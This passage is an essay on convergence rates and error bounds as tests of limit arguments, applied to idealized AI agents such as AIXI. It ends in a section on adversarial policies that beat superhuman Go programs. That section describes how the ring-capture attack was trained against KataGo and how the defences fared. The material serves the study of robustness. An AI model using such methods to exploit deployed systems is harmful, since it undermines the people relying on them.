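# Convergence rates and error bounds as tests of whether limit arguments apply

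## What a limit says about a finite system, and what it leaves open

A limit argument draws a conclusion about a finite system from what holds when some quantity goes to infinity or to zero. The quantity may be the number of particles in a gas, the size of a survey, the time an agent has had to learn, or the computation behind a decision. Physicists and statisticians routinely argue this way. Several well-known arguments about advanced AI have the same form. They start from a reasoner with unlimited computation or experience and end with a claim about machines that have large but finite amounts of them.

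Applying a limit result to a real system is often harmless. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, describes a gas whose particles take up no room and exert no forces on each other. No such gas exists, but Luo and Chua (2026) explain in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* why engineers may still use the law. The van der Waals equation adds one constant for the attraction between particles and another for their volume, and it reduces to the ideal law as both constants go to zero. The ideal law applies at low pressure and high temperature because the corrections are small there.

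Boiling and other phase transitions are harder cases. On the usual mathematical definition, they occur only in systems with infinitely many particles, but a real kettle of water contains a finite number. *Infinite Idealizations in Science*, by Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues, surveys the long dispute over these transitions. Its examples of idealization include point masses and perfectly rational agents.

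### The first trillion terms

A sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … converges to a limit L if for every tolerance ε > 0 there is a number N such that |aₙ − L| < ε for every n ≥ N. The trouble is that the definition requires N to exist but sets no upper bound on its size.

The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … converges to zero. If we replace each of its first trillion terms with 5,000, it still converges to zero. Someone who knows only the limit therefore knows nothing about the thousandth term, the billionth, or any other finite stretch of the sequence.

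The statistician Charles Geyer criticises his own field on this point. The standard way to fit a model is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values under which the observed data are most probable. Its textbook justification is a theorem about what happens as the sample size, n, goes to infinity. In *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT*, Geyer (2012) imagines an estimator that returns 42 for every sample smaller than ten billion and the maximum likelihood estimate for all others. By the usual asymptotic standard, this estimator is as good as maximum likelihood. He quotes the theorist Lucien Le Cam, who called limit theorems "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n". Geyer also asks what "n goes to infinity" could mean for data on the school districts of Minnesota, since the state has only so many of them.

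Limits are still useful, and Geyer keeps using them. In his view, a limit suggests a method, which then has to be checked at the actual sample size. One of his examples estimates the heritability of a trait in a population of related individuals. He simulated many data sets from the fitted model and looked at how the estimate behaved on them. With 500 individuals, the limiting formula was slightly biased and needed a correction. With 2,000, the bias was gone and the simulation could not improve on the formula. He could not have learned from a theorem about infinite samples whether 500 individuals were enough.

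### A limit with its error attached

Stirling's formula shows what the better situation looks like. The factorial n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and for large n

n! ≈ √(2πn) · (n/e)ⁿ.

Taken only as a limit theorem, Stirling's formula means that the ratio of n! to its approximation goes to 1 as n grows. Conrad, in *Stirling's Formula*, works out the case n = 10, where the formula gives 3,598,695.61 and the true value is 3,628,800, a shortfall of about 0.8%. The absolute error is around 30,104, and it grows without bound as n increases. At n = 20 it is roughly ten quadrillion, though the relative error has halved. Anyone using the formula therefore has to know whether the application depends on the relative error or the absolute error.

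How does one get from "the ratio goes to 1" to a figure for n = 10? Robbins (1955), in *A Remark on Stirling's Formula*, proved that for every n from 1 upward

n! = √(2πn) · (n/e)ⁿ · e^(rₙ), where 1/(12n + 1) < rₙ < 1/(12n).

The proof keeps the error terms that a cruder proof would discard. The logarithm of n! is the sum of log 2, log 3, and so on up to log n. Robbins treats each term as the area of a rectangle one unit wide, which equals the area under the logarithm curve, plus a small triangle, minus a thin sliver where the curve bulges above a straight line. The areas under the curve and the triangles can be summed exactly, so only the slivers need to be estimated. The sum of all the slivers determines the constant √(2π), and the sum from the nth onward is the error rₙ. The sliver at position p is smaller than (1/12)(1/p − 1/(p + 1)). When these bounds are added from p = n onward, neighbouring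 terms cancel, so rₙ is less than 1/(12n).

That inequality is an error bound, meaning that it caps the error at each finite size with every constant specified. At n = 10 it puts rₙ between 1/121 and 1/120, so 10! lies between about 3,628,560 and 3,628,810. The left-hand inequality is a lower bound on the error, which rules out Stirling's formula being much more accurate than the upper bound guarantees. Mathematicians are still improving the constants. *On Gautschi & Stirling Identities, Asymptotics and Inequalities* (2026) replaces the 1 in 12n + 1 with 6(√10 − 3), about 0.974, and calls the gain minuscule.

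A bound of this kind can settle questions that the limit alone cannot, such as how many digits 100! has. Stirling's formula gives the base-10 logarithm of 100! as 157.96…, which is close to 158, where the digit count would change. Conrad uses the upper bound to show that the error in that logarithm is at most 0.00036, so 100! has 158 digits.

Without an error bound, a long run of successes is weak evidence about the next case. For example, one can estimate the number of digits in n! by taking the base-10 logarithm of Stirling's formula, rounding down, and adding one. According to Conrad, this gives the right count for every n from 2 until it first fails at n = 6,561,101,970,383.

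### Rates, constants and waiting times

A rate of convergence describes how fast the error shrinks as n grows, which is more information than a bare limit gives but less than a full error bound. An error "of order 1/√n" is at most C/√n for some constant C, once n is large enough, so the cap halves each time n quadruples. Without a value for C, the rate doesn't give a numerical cap on the error. At the same rate, the cap falls below 0.01 just after 10,000 observations if C is 1, but only after ten billion if C is 1,000.

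Even where the theory is mature, error bounds often leave their constants unspecified. The prime number theorem describes how the primes thin out among large numbers, and one version of it gives an error of order x·exp(−c√(log x)) for some positive c. Terence Tao's slides on a project to make such constants explicit note that authors usually leave them unspecified because they are tedious to compute (Tao (2026), *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network*). *Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory network*, a description of the same project by IPAM, a mathematics institute at UCLA, says that bounds with unspecified constants still hold despite small slips in the argument, while a single arithmetic error can spoil a whole chain of explicit bounds. The project therefore plans to put the explicit results into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

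Most arguments about learning concern a whole class of cases rather than a single sequence, so it matters whether one waiting time covers them all. For example, the powers xⁿ go to zero for every x with 0 ≤ x < 1. They drop below 0.01 at n = 7 for x = 0.5, at n = 459 for x = 0.99, and at n = 46,050 for x = 0.9999. No single n works for every x, because xⁿ is still above 0.01 when x is close enough to 1. The convergence is therefore pointwise but not uniform. If x is restricted to the range from 0 to 0.9, 44 steps are enough for every x, and the convergence is uniform. In the definition of a limit, N may depend on both ε and x for pointwise convergence, but only on ε for uniform convergence.

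If x is the environment an agent faces and n is the time it spends learning, then "the agent eventually learns any environment in the class" is a pointwise claim. It can be true even if no training time is long enough for us to trust the agent in an environment we have not yet identified.

### The idealized agents, and regret

Three idealized agents do most of the work in limit arguments about AI.

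Ray Solomonoff developed a method in the 1960s for predicting the next symbol in a sequence. It takes every computer program that could have produced the symbols so far, weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, and averages their predictions. No computer can carry out this calculation. The predictor's total error over all time has a known upper bound, but the bound does not determine when the errors occur.

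AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, turns the predictor into an agent. It uses the predictor's weighting rule for every computable environment that fits its history, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. It is also uncomputable, and no general bound limits how much reward it loses while it learns.

The expected-utility maximizer is simpler and vaguer. It assigns a probability and a numerical utility to each possible outcome of an action, and picks the action with the highest average utility. The alignment reference site Arbital treats it as something real systems approach. Its article *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* argues that strong and general optimization will remove any departure from this pattern that leaves the system worse off and that a human could predict in advance, but gives no rate at which the departures disappear. AI Impacts'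 *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) argues that the same theorems imply some pressure toward coherence but do not guarantee that advanced systems will be coherent.

For agents that learn, the usual measure of error is regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for its true environment. Suppose an agent has ten pulls on two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 each time and the right gives 0.5, but the agent does not know this. The best policy always pulls left and earns 10. If the agent pulls right four times and then left six times, it earns 2 + 6 = 8, so its regret is 2, or 0.2 per pull. If it keeps pulling left after the tenth pull, its total regret stays at 2 and its average regret per pull approaches zero.

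Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step goes to zero. Regret that grows as the square root of time qualifies. With a constant of 1, it is 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000, so the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01. But the regret of an agent that pulls the wrong lever a trillion times before switching for good is also sublinear. If each wrong pull loses 0.5, the agent loses 500 billion in total, yet its average loss still goes to zero. As with the altered sequence, a claim of sublinear regret without constants doesn't rule out any finite number of early mistakes.

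### What to ask of a limit argument

Four questions follow from all this, and they are best asked in order.

1. **What converges, and to what?** With Stirling's formula it is the ratio and not the difference. Closeness can also get lost in later steps: 1.001 is close to 1, but its ten-thousandth power is about 22,000. And a system can approach a limit while one of its properties does not. Luo and Chua give the example of a curved spacetime that flattens as the cosmological constant goes to zero, while the energy jumps.

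2. **Does one rate cover all the cases?** If convergence is only pointwise, a conclusion about each case "eventually" gives no date by which it holds for the case at hand.

3. **How large is the error at the real size?** This needs constants, and it needs a tolerance to compare them with. Luo and Chua discuss the common shortcut of replacing sin θ with θ. At one degree the relative error is about 0.005%, and at thirty degrees nearly 5%. Whether that is acceptable depends on what one is measuring, though, as they insist, this does not make the answer a matter of taste.

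4. **If no rate is known, can one be had?** Sometimes a proof contains a rate that its author never wrote down. Sometimes one can only measure the error at several sizes and extrapolate, or simulate at the actual size as Geyer did. Le Cam's experience is a warning here: he wanted approximation bounds in place of limits, and found that those he could get were too often too crude to use.

The order matters because a small error doesn't help if it is in the wrong quantity, and a good rate for one environment may not help in the next. The worked examples come from physics and statistics. The harder cases are Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI; learning agents whose designers restrict the environment or allow outside help; and the claim that capable systems approach expected-utility maximization. The same questions apply to theorems about power-seeking and about the world models inside capable agents,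 where the proofs may assume exact optimality, which real agents don't reach. They also apply to alignment methods with explicit bounds on how hard a system may optimize a flawed score or on how much data and human attention it needs.

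## First check: what exactly converges, and to what

As a system grows, one of its properties can approach a limit, and the system itself can approach an infinite counterpart. Neither fact guarantees that the infinite counterpart has the limiting property. To keep the two kinds of limit separate, the philosopher of physics John Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes approximations from idealizations. An approximation is an inexact description of the system of interest, while an idealization is another system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties describe the first one inexactly.

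Take a unit mass that falls from rest through thin air. After time t its speed is

(g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + …,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the friction. When k is small and the fall has just begun, gt alone is a good approximation. A mass falling in a vacuum has a speed of exactly gt, so in this case there is also an idealization. With a colony of bacteria there isn't. The exponential growth law fits better as the colony grows, because it matters less that bacteria come in whole numbers. But an infinite colony would not fit the law perfectly, since the law would then reduce to "infinity equals infinity".

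### Three shapes

Norton's clearest examples concern the ratio of surface area to volume.

A capsule is a cylinder with half a sphere on each end. If the cylinder has radius 1 and length a, the capsule's ratio of surface area to volume is (2πa + 4π)/(πa + 4π/3), which is 2.118 at a = 10 and 2.0013 at a = 1,000, and approaches 2 as a grows. An infinite cylinder of radius 1 has an area of 2π and a volume of π per unit of length, so its ratio is also 2. We can therefore safely use the infinite cylinder's ratio for a very long capsule.

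The ratio of a sphere's surface area to its volume is 3/r, where r is the radius, so it goes to zero as the sphere grows. But there is no infinite sphere with a ratio of zero, because its points would have to be infinitely far from its centre, and no point in space is. Zero is the limit of the ratios of finite spheres, and it can still serve as an approximation for large ones.

Suppose a sphere of radius 1 is stretched along one axis into an ellipsoid of half-length a. As a grows, the shape approaches an infinite cylinder, whose ratio of surface area to volume is 2, but the ellipsoid's ratio approaches 3π/4, about 2.3562. It is 2.367 at a = 10 and 2.3563 at a = 100. Using the cylinder's ratio for a very long ellipsoid would give a value about 15% too low. Any section of fixed length around the middle does become cylindrical, but the ratio depends on the whole body, and the radius halfway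 from the center to the tip is 0.866 however long the ellipsoid gets.

AIXI is an idealization in Norton's sense, so a theorem about AIXI is like a fact about the infinite cylinder. Someone still has to show that agents with increasing computation approach the same property.

### When the infinite system misbehaves

An average can converge even when the details do not. Norton considers a checkerboard whose squares shrink at every stage. Half the area is always black, but the colouring does not converge to an even grey, because every point is either black or white at each stage and many points never settle on one colour. The point (1/3, 2/5), for example, repeats the sequence white, white, black, black forever.

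Infinite systems can also violate laws that all their finite versions obey. Norton's example is a row of masses in which springs join each mass to its neighbours. A finite row at rest stays at rest, but an infinite row can start moving by itself. Suppose two neighbouring masses begin to move so gently that their velocity and all its derivatives are zero at the start. Newton's law then determines how the third mass must move to drive the second, how the fourth must move to drive the third, and so on. This construction fails in a finite row because the last mass has nothing beyond it to drive it. An infinite row has no last mass, so energy can appear without a source and the starting state no longer determines what follows.

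Physicists who use infinite systems add conditions to exclude such motions. They know what to exclude because they know how finite systems behave. Norton concludes that where the infinite and finite systems conflict, physicists should go by the finite ones.

### The dispute over phase transitions

Statistical mechanics derives the bulk behaviour of a magnet from its partition function, a sum with one term for each arrangement of its atomic spins. If each of N spins can point up or down, the sum has 2^N terms, all positive exponentials. A finite sum of exponentials is analytic, so it has no jumps or kinks. On the usual definition, a phase transition requires a jump or a kink, so no finite magnet can have a phase transition.

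Batterman (2004), in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, argues from this that the infinite limit cannot be eliminated. He calls a limit regular if the behaviour on the way to it smoothly approaches the behaviour at it, and singular if the behaviour at the limit is different in kind. In his view, boiling is a real physical discontinuity, and only a curve with a break represents it faithfully. He writes, "Smooth curves are smooth no matter how sharp they appear." He accepts infinite idealizations away from critical points, where he calls them controllable because theory lets one work out how a large finite system departs from the infinite one. At a critical point, he says, that sense of approximation is lost. His example is mean field theory, which treats each spin as interacting only with the average of all the others. It predicts that magnetization vanishes as the square root of the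 distance from the critical temperature, an exponent of 0.5, while the measured exponent is about 0.325.

*Less is Different* (Butterfield 2011) gives a simple family of functions. For each N, let g_N(x) be −1 when x is below −1/N, +1 when x is above 1/N, and Nx in between. We can read x as the magnetic field on a magnet with N sites and g_N(x) as roughly its average magnetization. Every g_N is continuous, but as N grows the slope gets steeper, and the limit function jumps from −1 to +1 at zero. Now let f_N be 0 if g_N is continuous and 1 if it is not. Then f_N is 0 for every finite N, but the same rule assigns 1 to the limit function.

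Someone who looks only at f sees a mysterious break between the finite and the infinite, but the values of g have no such break. At a field of 0.001, g_N is 0.01 for N = 10, 0.5 for N = 500, and exactly 1 for every N from 1,000 upward. At N = 10²³, the continuous curve differs from the discontinuous limit only for fields within 10⁻²³ of zero. Butterfield concludes that a weaker form of the new behaviour appears before the limit, and that this weaker form is the physically real one. Later writers call this Butterfield's principle. In *Confusions over Reduction and Emergence*, Norton accepts it for phase transitions.

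Batterman is right that closeness in g does not produce closeness in f. A magnet does not become slightly discontinuous as N increases, so a theorem about the discontinuity itself does not carry over to finite magnets. But the evidence favours Butterfield on what happens in real materials. Norton quotes the physicist Michael Fisher, who reports that the transition is rounded off in experiments on deliberately small samples. Norton also points out that a perfectly sharp transition would refute the theory that ordinary matter consists of finitely many atoms. Butterfield quotes a later paper in which Batterman calls his own talk of genuine physical singularities sloppy.

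The exponent of 0.325 doesn't require an infinite system either. Physicists obtain good values for such exponents with renormalization, which repeatedly groups neighbouring spins into blocks and treats each block as a new spin. Each step requires the old and new descriptions to have the same partition function. In an infinite system that function is zero or infinite, so the requirement imposes no constraint. Norton infers that the successful results are limits of the properties of finite systems, and that physicists can get them without examining an infinite magnet. Wayne (2010) similarly argues in *Emergence and Singular Limits* that the underlying equations fully explain the behaviour of the van der Pol oscillator, even though a singular limit is present.

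Spontaneous symmetry breaking is a harder case for Butterfield. A magnet cooled with no outside field becomes magnetized in one direction, although nothing favours that direction over any other. Landsman (2013), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Quantum Systems*, describes how the effect seems to disappear from the theory as soon as one removes the infinite idealization, even though real, finite materials show it. Butterfield has no obvious steepening curve to appeal to here. Fraser, in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Finite Systems*, still sees prospects for explaining the effect through the properties of large finite systems.

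A toy model suggests where such an explanation might start. Suppose that all N spins of a magnet always point the same way, and that a weak field h favours "up". In suitable units the average magnetization is tanh(Nh), which is near 0 when Nh is small and near 1 when it is large. If h goes to zero while N stays fixed, the magnetization vanishes. If N goes to infinity first, the magnetization is 1 for every positive field, and it stays at 1 as the field goes to zero. For a real magnet with N = 10²³, a field of 10⁻²⁰ makes Nh equal to 1,000, so the magnetization is almost exactly 1. The finite theory gives no direction only if the field is unrealistically small, well below 10⁻²³, and a field of exactly zero is an idealization, as is an infinite N.

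### Size first or time first

The same problem arises with size and time, where it determines whether a system reaches equilibrium. The mathematician Mark Kac devised a model in which both outcomes occur. N balls, each black or white, sit at N sites around a ring, and some of the sites are marked. All the balls start white. At each step, every ball moves one site along, and a ball that leaves a marked site changes colour.

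*A rigourous demonstration of the validity of Boltzmann's scenario* (2017) analyses the case where each site independently carries a mark with probability μ. Up to step N, no ball passes the same site twice, so each step multiplies the expected imbalance between white and black by 1 − 2μ. After t steps, the average imbalance as a fraction of all balls is (1 − 2μ)^t. With μ = 0.1, this is about 0.11 after ten steps and 0.01 after twenty, so the ring seems to be settling into an even mixture.

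But after N steps every ball has passed every mark exactly once, and all the balls have the same colour again. After 2N steps they are all white. A ring of 1,000 sites that looked well mixed at step 50 returns to its starting state at step 2,000.

If N goes to infinity first and t afterwards, the imbalance decays to zero. If t goes to infinity with N fixed, the imbalance has no limit, because the ring repeats itself every 2N steps. *Macroscopic dynamical fluctuations in Kac ring model* (2021) fixes a span of time and then lets N grow, so the recurrence eventually falls outside that span. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) calls the mixed state of a finite ring a pseudo-equilibrium and says it lasts an exponentially long time. That can't be right for this model, because its full period is only 2N steps.

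One can avoid choosing an order of limits by letting time and size grow together under a stated condition. The 2017 paper proves a result of this type. For any α between 0 and 1, a large ring is very probably close to an even mixture at any given time after an initial settling period and before ½N^α. Unlike either iterated limit, this result specifies which times go with which sizes.

Heat flow gives a second example. In *Entropic Fluctuations in Quantum Statistical Mechanics*, Jakšić, Ogata and colleagues (2011) join a short chain of oscillators to two long chains that act as heat reservoirs at temperatures T_L and T_R. If the reservoirs are finite, the average rate of entropy production goes to zero in the long run, and there is no permanent flow of heat. If the reservoirs are made infinite before the long-time limit is taken, heat keeps flowing and the rate settles at κ(T_L − T_R)²/(T_L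 T_R), where κ = (√5 − 1)/2π, or about 0.197. This rate is about 0.098 when one reservoir is twice as hot as the other.

Coveney and Coveney (2026), in *Irreversibility, equilibrium and measurement in quantum mechanics*, hold that to describe the world, the limit of infinite size must be taken before the limit of infinite time. They argue that the time a finite quantum system takes to return to its initial state grows at least exponentially with the number of particles, and that for 10²³ particles it vastly exceeds the age of the universe. This is a good argument, but it rests on a comparison between two finite times, the length of an observation and the time to recurrence. The infinite system is a convenient summary of that comparison. In a system that recurs sooner, such as the Kac ring, taking the size limit first could mislead within the period of interest.

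### Results that hold at every size

Some results need no rate of convergence because they do not rely on a limit. One example is the proof that finite magnets have no perfectly sharp transitions. A sum of 2^N exponentials is analytic for every finite number of spins N, so the proof applies to 10²³ spins as well as to ten.

Jakšić and colleagues prove an inequality of this kind for their chain. The average entropy production over any period is zero or more, for reservoirs of any size. They show that the average total produced equals a measure of how far the state of the chain and its reservoirs has moved from where it began. That measure cannot be negative, because log y ≤ y − 1 for every positive y. They also prove that, over a time t, an average entropy production rate of −s is exactly e^(ts) times less likely than a rate of +s. With s = 0.1 and t = 100, entropy is about 22,000 times less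 likely to fall at that rate than to rise at it. These results hold for a finite chain over a finite time, but they assume a particular starting state in which each part has its own temperature.

An argument built on such a result can skip the questions about rates only if its conclusion needs nothing stronger than that result. The inequality rules out negative entropy production on average, but it allows zero, which is where the finite chain ends up. Anyone who needs a positive rate still has to say how long a reservoir of a given size can sustain it.

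## Second check: whether one rate covers every case

For x between 0 and 1, the powers xⁿ go to zero, but more slowly the closer x is to 1. Solving xⁿ = 0.01 gives n = 4.605/(−log x), where 4.605 is the natural logarithm of 100. If x = 1 − δ for a small δ, then −log x is close to δ, so n is close to 4.605/δ. This is about 4,600 steps when δ is a thousandth and about 4.6 million when δ is a millionth.

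More steps move the hard cases closer to 1 but do not eliminate them. At x = 1 − 1/n, xⁿ is about 0.37 whether n is 100 or 10,000. The average of xⁿ over the whole interval does shrink toward 0, since it equals 1/(n + 1), which is 0.001 after 999 steps. Someone who tested random values of x would therefore conclude that xⁿ had almost vanished, even though, for any n, they could choose an x that keeps xⁿ as close to 1 as they liked.

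### When a uniform bound is needed

A bound for one system is enough if that system is the only one in question. If an engineer has measured x at 0.99, 459 steps bring xⁿ below 0.01, and it doesn't matter that values closer to 1 would need more steps.

A claim about an unknown member of a class needs a bound that holds for every member the evidence has not excluded. If the engineer knows only that x is at most 0.99, 459 steps are still enough, because smaller values converge faster. But if all she knows is that x is below 1, no number of steps is enough for every possible x. AIXI's class contains every computable environment, and no single learning time covers them all.

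A known probability distribution over the cases can sometimes replace a uniform bound. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, 459 steps are enough with 99% probability. But this guarantee no longer holds if the distribution changes or an opponent picks x.

### Hodges' estimator

The statistician Joseph Hodges devised a famous example of a misleading pointwise limit but never published it. It first appeared in Le Cam's doctoral thesis.

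Suppose we take n independent measurements of an unknown number θ, each with normally distributed noise of variance 1. The obvious estimate is the sample mean, whose mean squared error is 1/n for every θ. Multiplying this error by n gives a scaled error of exactly 1 at every sample size, a convenient standard of comparison.

Hodges' estimator returns the sample mean if that mean is further from zero than n^(−1/4), and returns 0 otherwise.

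If θ is 0, the sample mean typically lies about 1/√n from zero, well inside the threshold. At n = 10,000, that distance is about 0.01 and the threshold is 0.1. The estimator therefore almost always returns exactly 0, the correct value. If θ is anything else, the threshold eventually shrinks below |θ|, and from then on the estimator almost always returns the sample mean. In the limit, the scaled error is 0 at θ = 0 and 1 everywhere else, so Hodges' estimator appears to beat the sample mean at θ = 0 and match it everywhere else.

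The estimator does badly when θ is close to the threshold. If θ equals n^(−1/4), the sample mean falls below the threshold about half the time. The estimator then returns 0 and is off by θ, which gives a scaled squared error of n·θ² = √n. The scaled squared error averages 1 the other half of the time, so the overall average is (√n + 1)/2.

| Sample size n | Scaled error at θ = 0 | Scaled error at θ = 0.1 | Threshold n^(−1/4) | Scaled error with θ at the threshold |
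|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.019 | 1.08 | 0.316 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | below 0.000001 | 10.0 | 0.178 | 16.3 |
| 10,000 | below 0.000001 | 50.5 | 0.100 | 50.5 |
| 100,000 | below 0.000001 | 1.00 | 0.056 | 158.6 |
| 1,000,000 | below 0.000001 | 1.00 | 0.032 | 500.5 |

As the sample size grows, the error at θ = 0.1 rises to about fifty times that of the sample mean and then falls again. The error rises and falls this way at every fixed θ other than zero, which is why the pointwise limit looks so good. But by the time it has fallen at one θ, it has risen at a smaller θ to an even larger multiple of the sample mean's error.

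The unscaled mean squared error of Hodges' estimator goes to zero uniformly, since at the threshold it is about 1/(2√n). But the estimator does not do as well as the sample mean uniformly over θ. To guarantee a root-mean-square error of 0.01 for every θ, the sample mean needs 10,000 measurements and Hodges' estimator needs more than 25 million.

### The same fault in model selection

Hodges' estimator is contrived, but some methods that statisticians recommend have the same fault. A regression may start with many candidate variables, most of them irrelevant. A sparse method sets the irrelevant coefficients to exactly zero, with a probability that goes to 1 as the data grow. Some sparse methods have what the statisticians Fan and Li named the oracle property, meaning that in the limit, the estimates behave as if the zero coefficients had been known in advance.

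Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, prove that the worst-case scaled error of every sparse method grows without limit as n increases, while that of ordinary least squares stays bounded. Their proof starts with the case where all the true coefficients are zero, in which a sparse method returns zero with probability approaching 1. If the coefficients are instead s/√n for some fixed s, the data are so similar that any event whose probability approaches 1 in the first case also has probability approaching 1 in the second. The method therefore still returns zero with probability approaching 1, and its error is then s/√n, or s after scaling. Because s can be arbitrarily large, the worst-case scaled error grows without limit.

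Leeb and Pötscher also measured the effect at ordinary sample sizes. Fan and Li had tested their own method, SCAD, on a single set of eight coefficients, five of them zero. Leeb and Pötscher moved those five away from zero in small steps, up to 8/√n, and simulated 500 data sets at each of 101 positions. SCAD had a smaller error than least squares at Fan and Li's original coefficients. At its worst position, its error grew from about twice that of least squares with 60 observations to about three times with 960. When they used Fan and Li's original tuning range, which does not satisfy the conditions for sparsity in the limit, the worst ratio stayed near two as the sample grew.

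Leeb and Pötscher object to using the oracle property to justify pulling estimates toward zero. They don't object to the practice itself, which usually helps when there are many variables and few data. They repeat a warning from the statistician Jaroslav Hájek: "Especially misinformative can be those limit results that are not uniform."

### No rate for every learning problem

Hodges' estimator can be replaced with the sample mean, which has a single rate for every θ, but in classification there may be no method with a single rate for every source of data. A classifier predicts a yes-or-no label from some measurements. The Bayes error of a data source is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on it. Some learning methods approach the Bayes error on every source as the sample grows. Nearest-neighbour classification, which takes a vote among the most similar past examples, does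 this if the number of neighbours grows at a suitable pace.

No sample size is enough for every source, though. We can show this by dividing the possible measurements into 10 million equally likely cells and tossing a coin once to label each cell. After a million examples, a learner has seen at most a tenth of the cells and can only guess in the rest. Its expected error, averaged over the coin tosses, is therefore at least 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. So at least one labelling gives an expected error of 45% or more, although the Bayes error is zero.

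The learner would eventually master this source. If it only memorizes labels, its expected error falls to about 0.3% after 50 million examples. But on a source with 500 million cells, its expected error after the same number of examples would again be 45%.

Here the bad source changes with the sample size, but a single source can also rule out a given rate. Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, proved that for every learning method and every sequence of positive numbers aₙ that goes to zero, however slowly, there is a fixed source on which the method's error exceeds the Bayes error by more than aₙ at infinitely many sample sizes. For example, aₙ could be 1/log₁₀ n, which is still 0.1 at ten billion examples. A method can therefore be consistent on every source while no rate holds for all of them.

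The theorem covers all sources, but a uniform rate can still exist if the learner only has to match the best rule in some limited class. The VC dimension of a class, V, is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. If V is finite, the excess error can shrink in proportion to √(V/n) for every source. If V is infinite, no nontrivial guarantee holds for all sources, as Devroye and Lugosi (1995) point out.

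*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) proves, without assuming that any rule in the class is correct, that the best achievable rate for any class takes one of four forms: e^(−n), e^(−o(n)) (slightly slower than exponential), o(n^(−1/2)) (faster than one over the square root of n), or arbitrarily slow. These rates are universal but not uniform, because the constants may differ from source to source. Even a rate of e^(−n) therefore doesn't by itself give a sample size that works for a source one has not yet identified.

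### Superhuman Go programs and the opponents that beat them

In a two-player game, the cases are the possible opponents. A Nash equilibrium strategy for Go would guarantee at least a certain result against all of them. Idealized forms of self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself, provably converge to an equilibrium in the limit. Real programs stop after finite training, and people usually judge them by their results against other strong players.

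KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, is superhuman by that measure. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he was not confident he could do so consistently.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo, whose moves it could predict by querying KataGo's network, and its training used about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

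KataGo loses less often when it searches ahead, but it still loses most games. Without search, it lost essentially every game. When it examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, it lost 72% of 50 games.

The attacker loses to amateur Go players. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the trick from its game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and it had years of strong results against ordinary opponents, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

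KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the defended program at 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The first was KataGo's own defence with more training. The second alternated nine rounds of attack and defence. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

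| Defence | New attack | Positions the defender examines per move | Games the attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
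| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round program beat all the attackers from earlier rounds but still often lost to new ones. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring that look much alike to a person. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, but they found no defence that also worked against future attacks.

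The defences did make winning harder. The attacker that won 81% of its games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the 65% in the first row falls to 27% at 65,536 positions.

Later work has not closed the gap. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed convolutional and transformer layers and cut the original attacker's success rate from 70% to 24%. But they did not train a new attacker against their network, so their result covers only the original one. Both Go teams had suggested training against a population of opponents. Outside Go, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two such methods, League and PSRO. These generally produced policies that were harder to exploit than one trained alone, but an opponent trained specifically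 against each policy eventually beat it more than half the time. None of the policies is therefore an exact equilibrium, and how far each is from one depends on how much the opponent's win rate exceeds half.

Attacking a program can establish only a lower bound on its worst-case loss, because a better attacker may exist. An upper bound requires a proof that covers every reply, and computers can supply one for some Go positions. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 solved problems on the full-size board, each about whether a group of stones can survive. The solver searches through moves and replies, and each time it settles a line of play, it works out which part of the board the outcome depended on. It can then discard moves outside that zone. The resulting solution tree is a proof, with an answer to every reply that could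 matter. The proof holds against every opponent, but only for the position solved.

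## Third check: how large the error is at realistic sizes and times

Even a rate that covers every case is of little use until someone calculates the error for the system at hand. This is easy for the central limit theorem, because mathematicians know the constant in its error bound to within about 13%.

### The central limit theorem with its error attached

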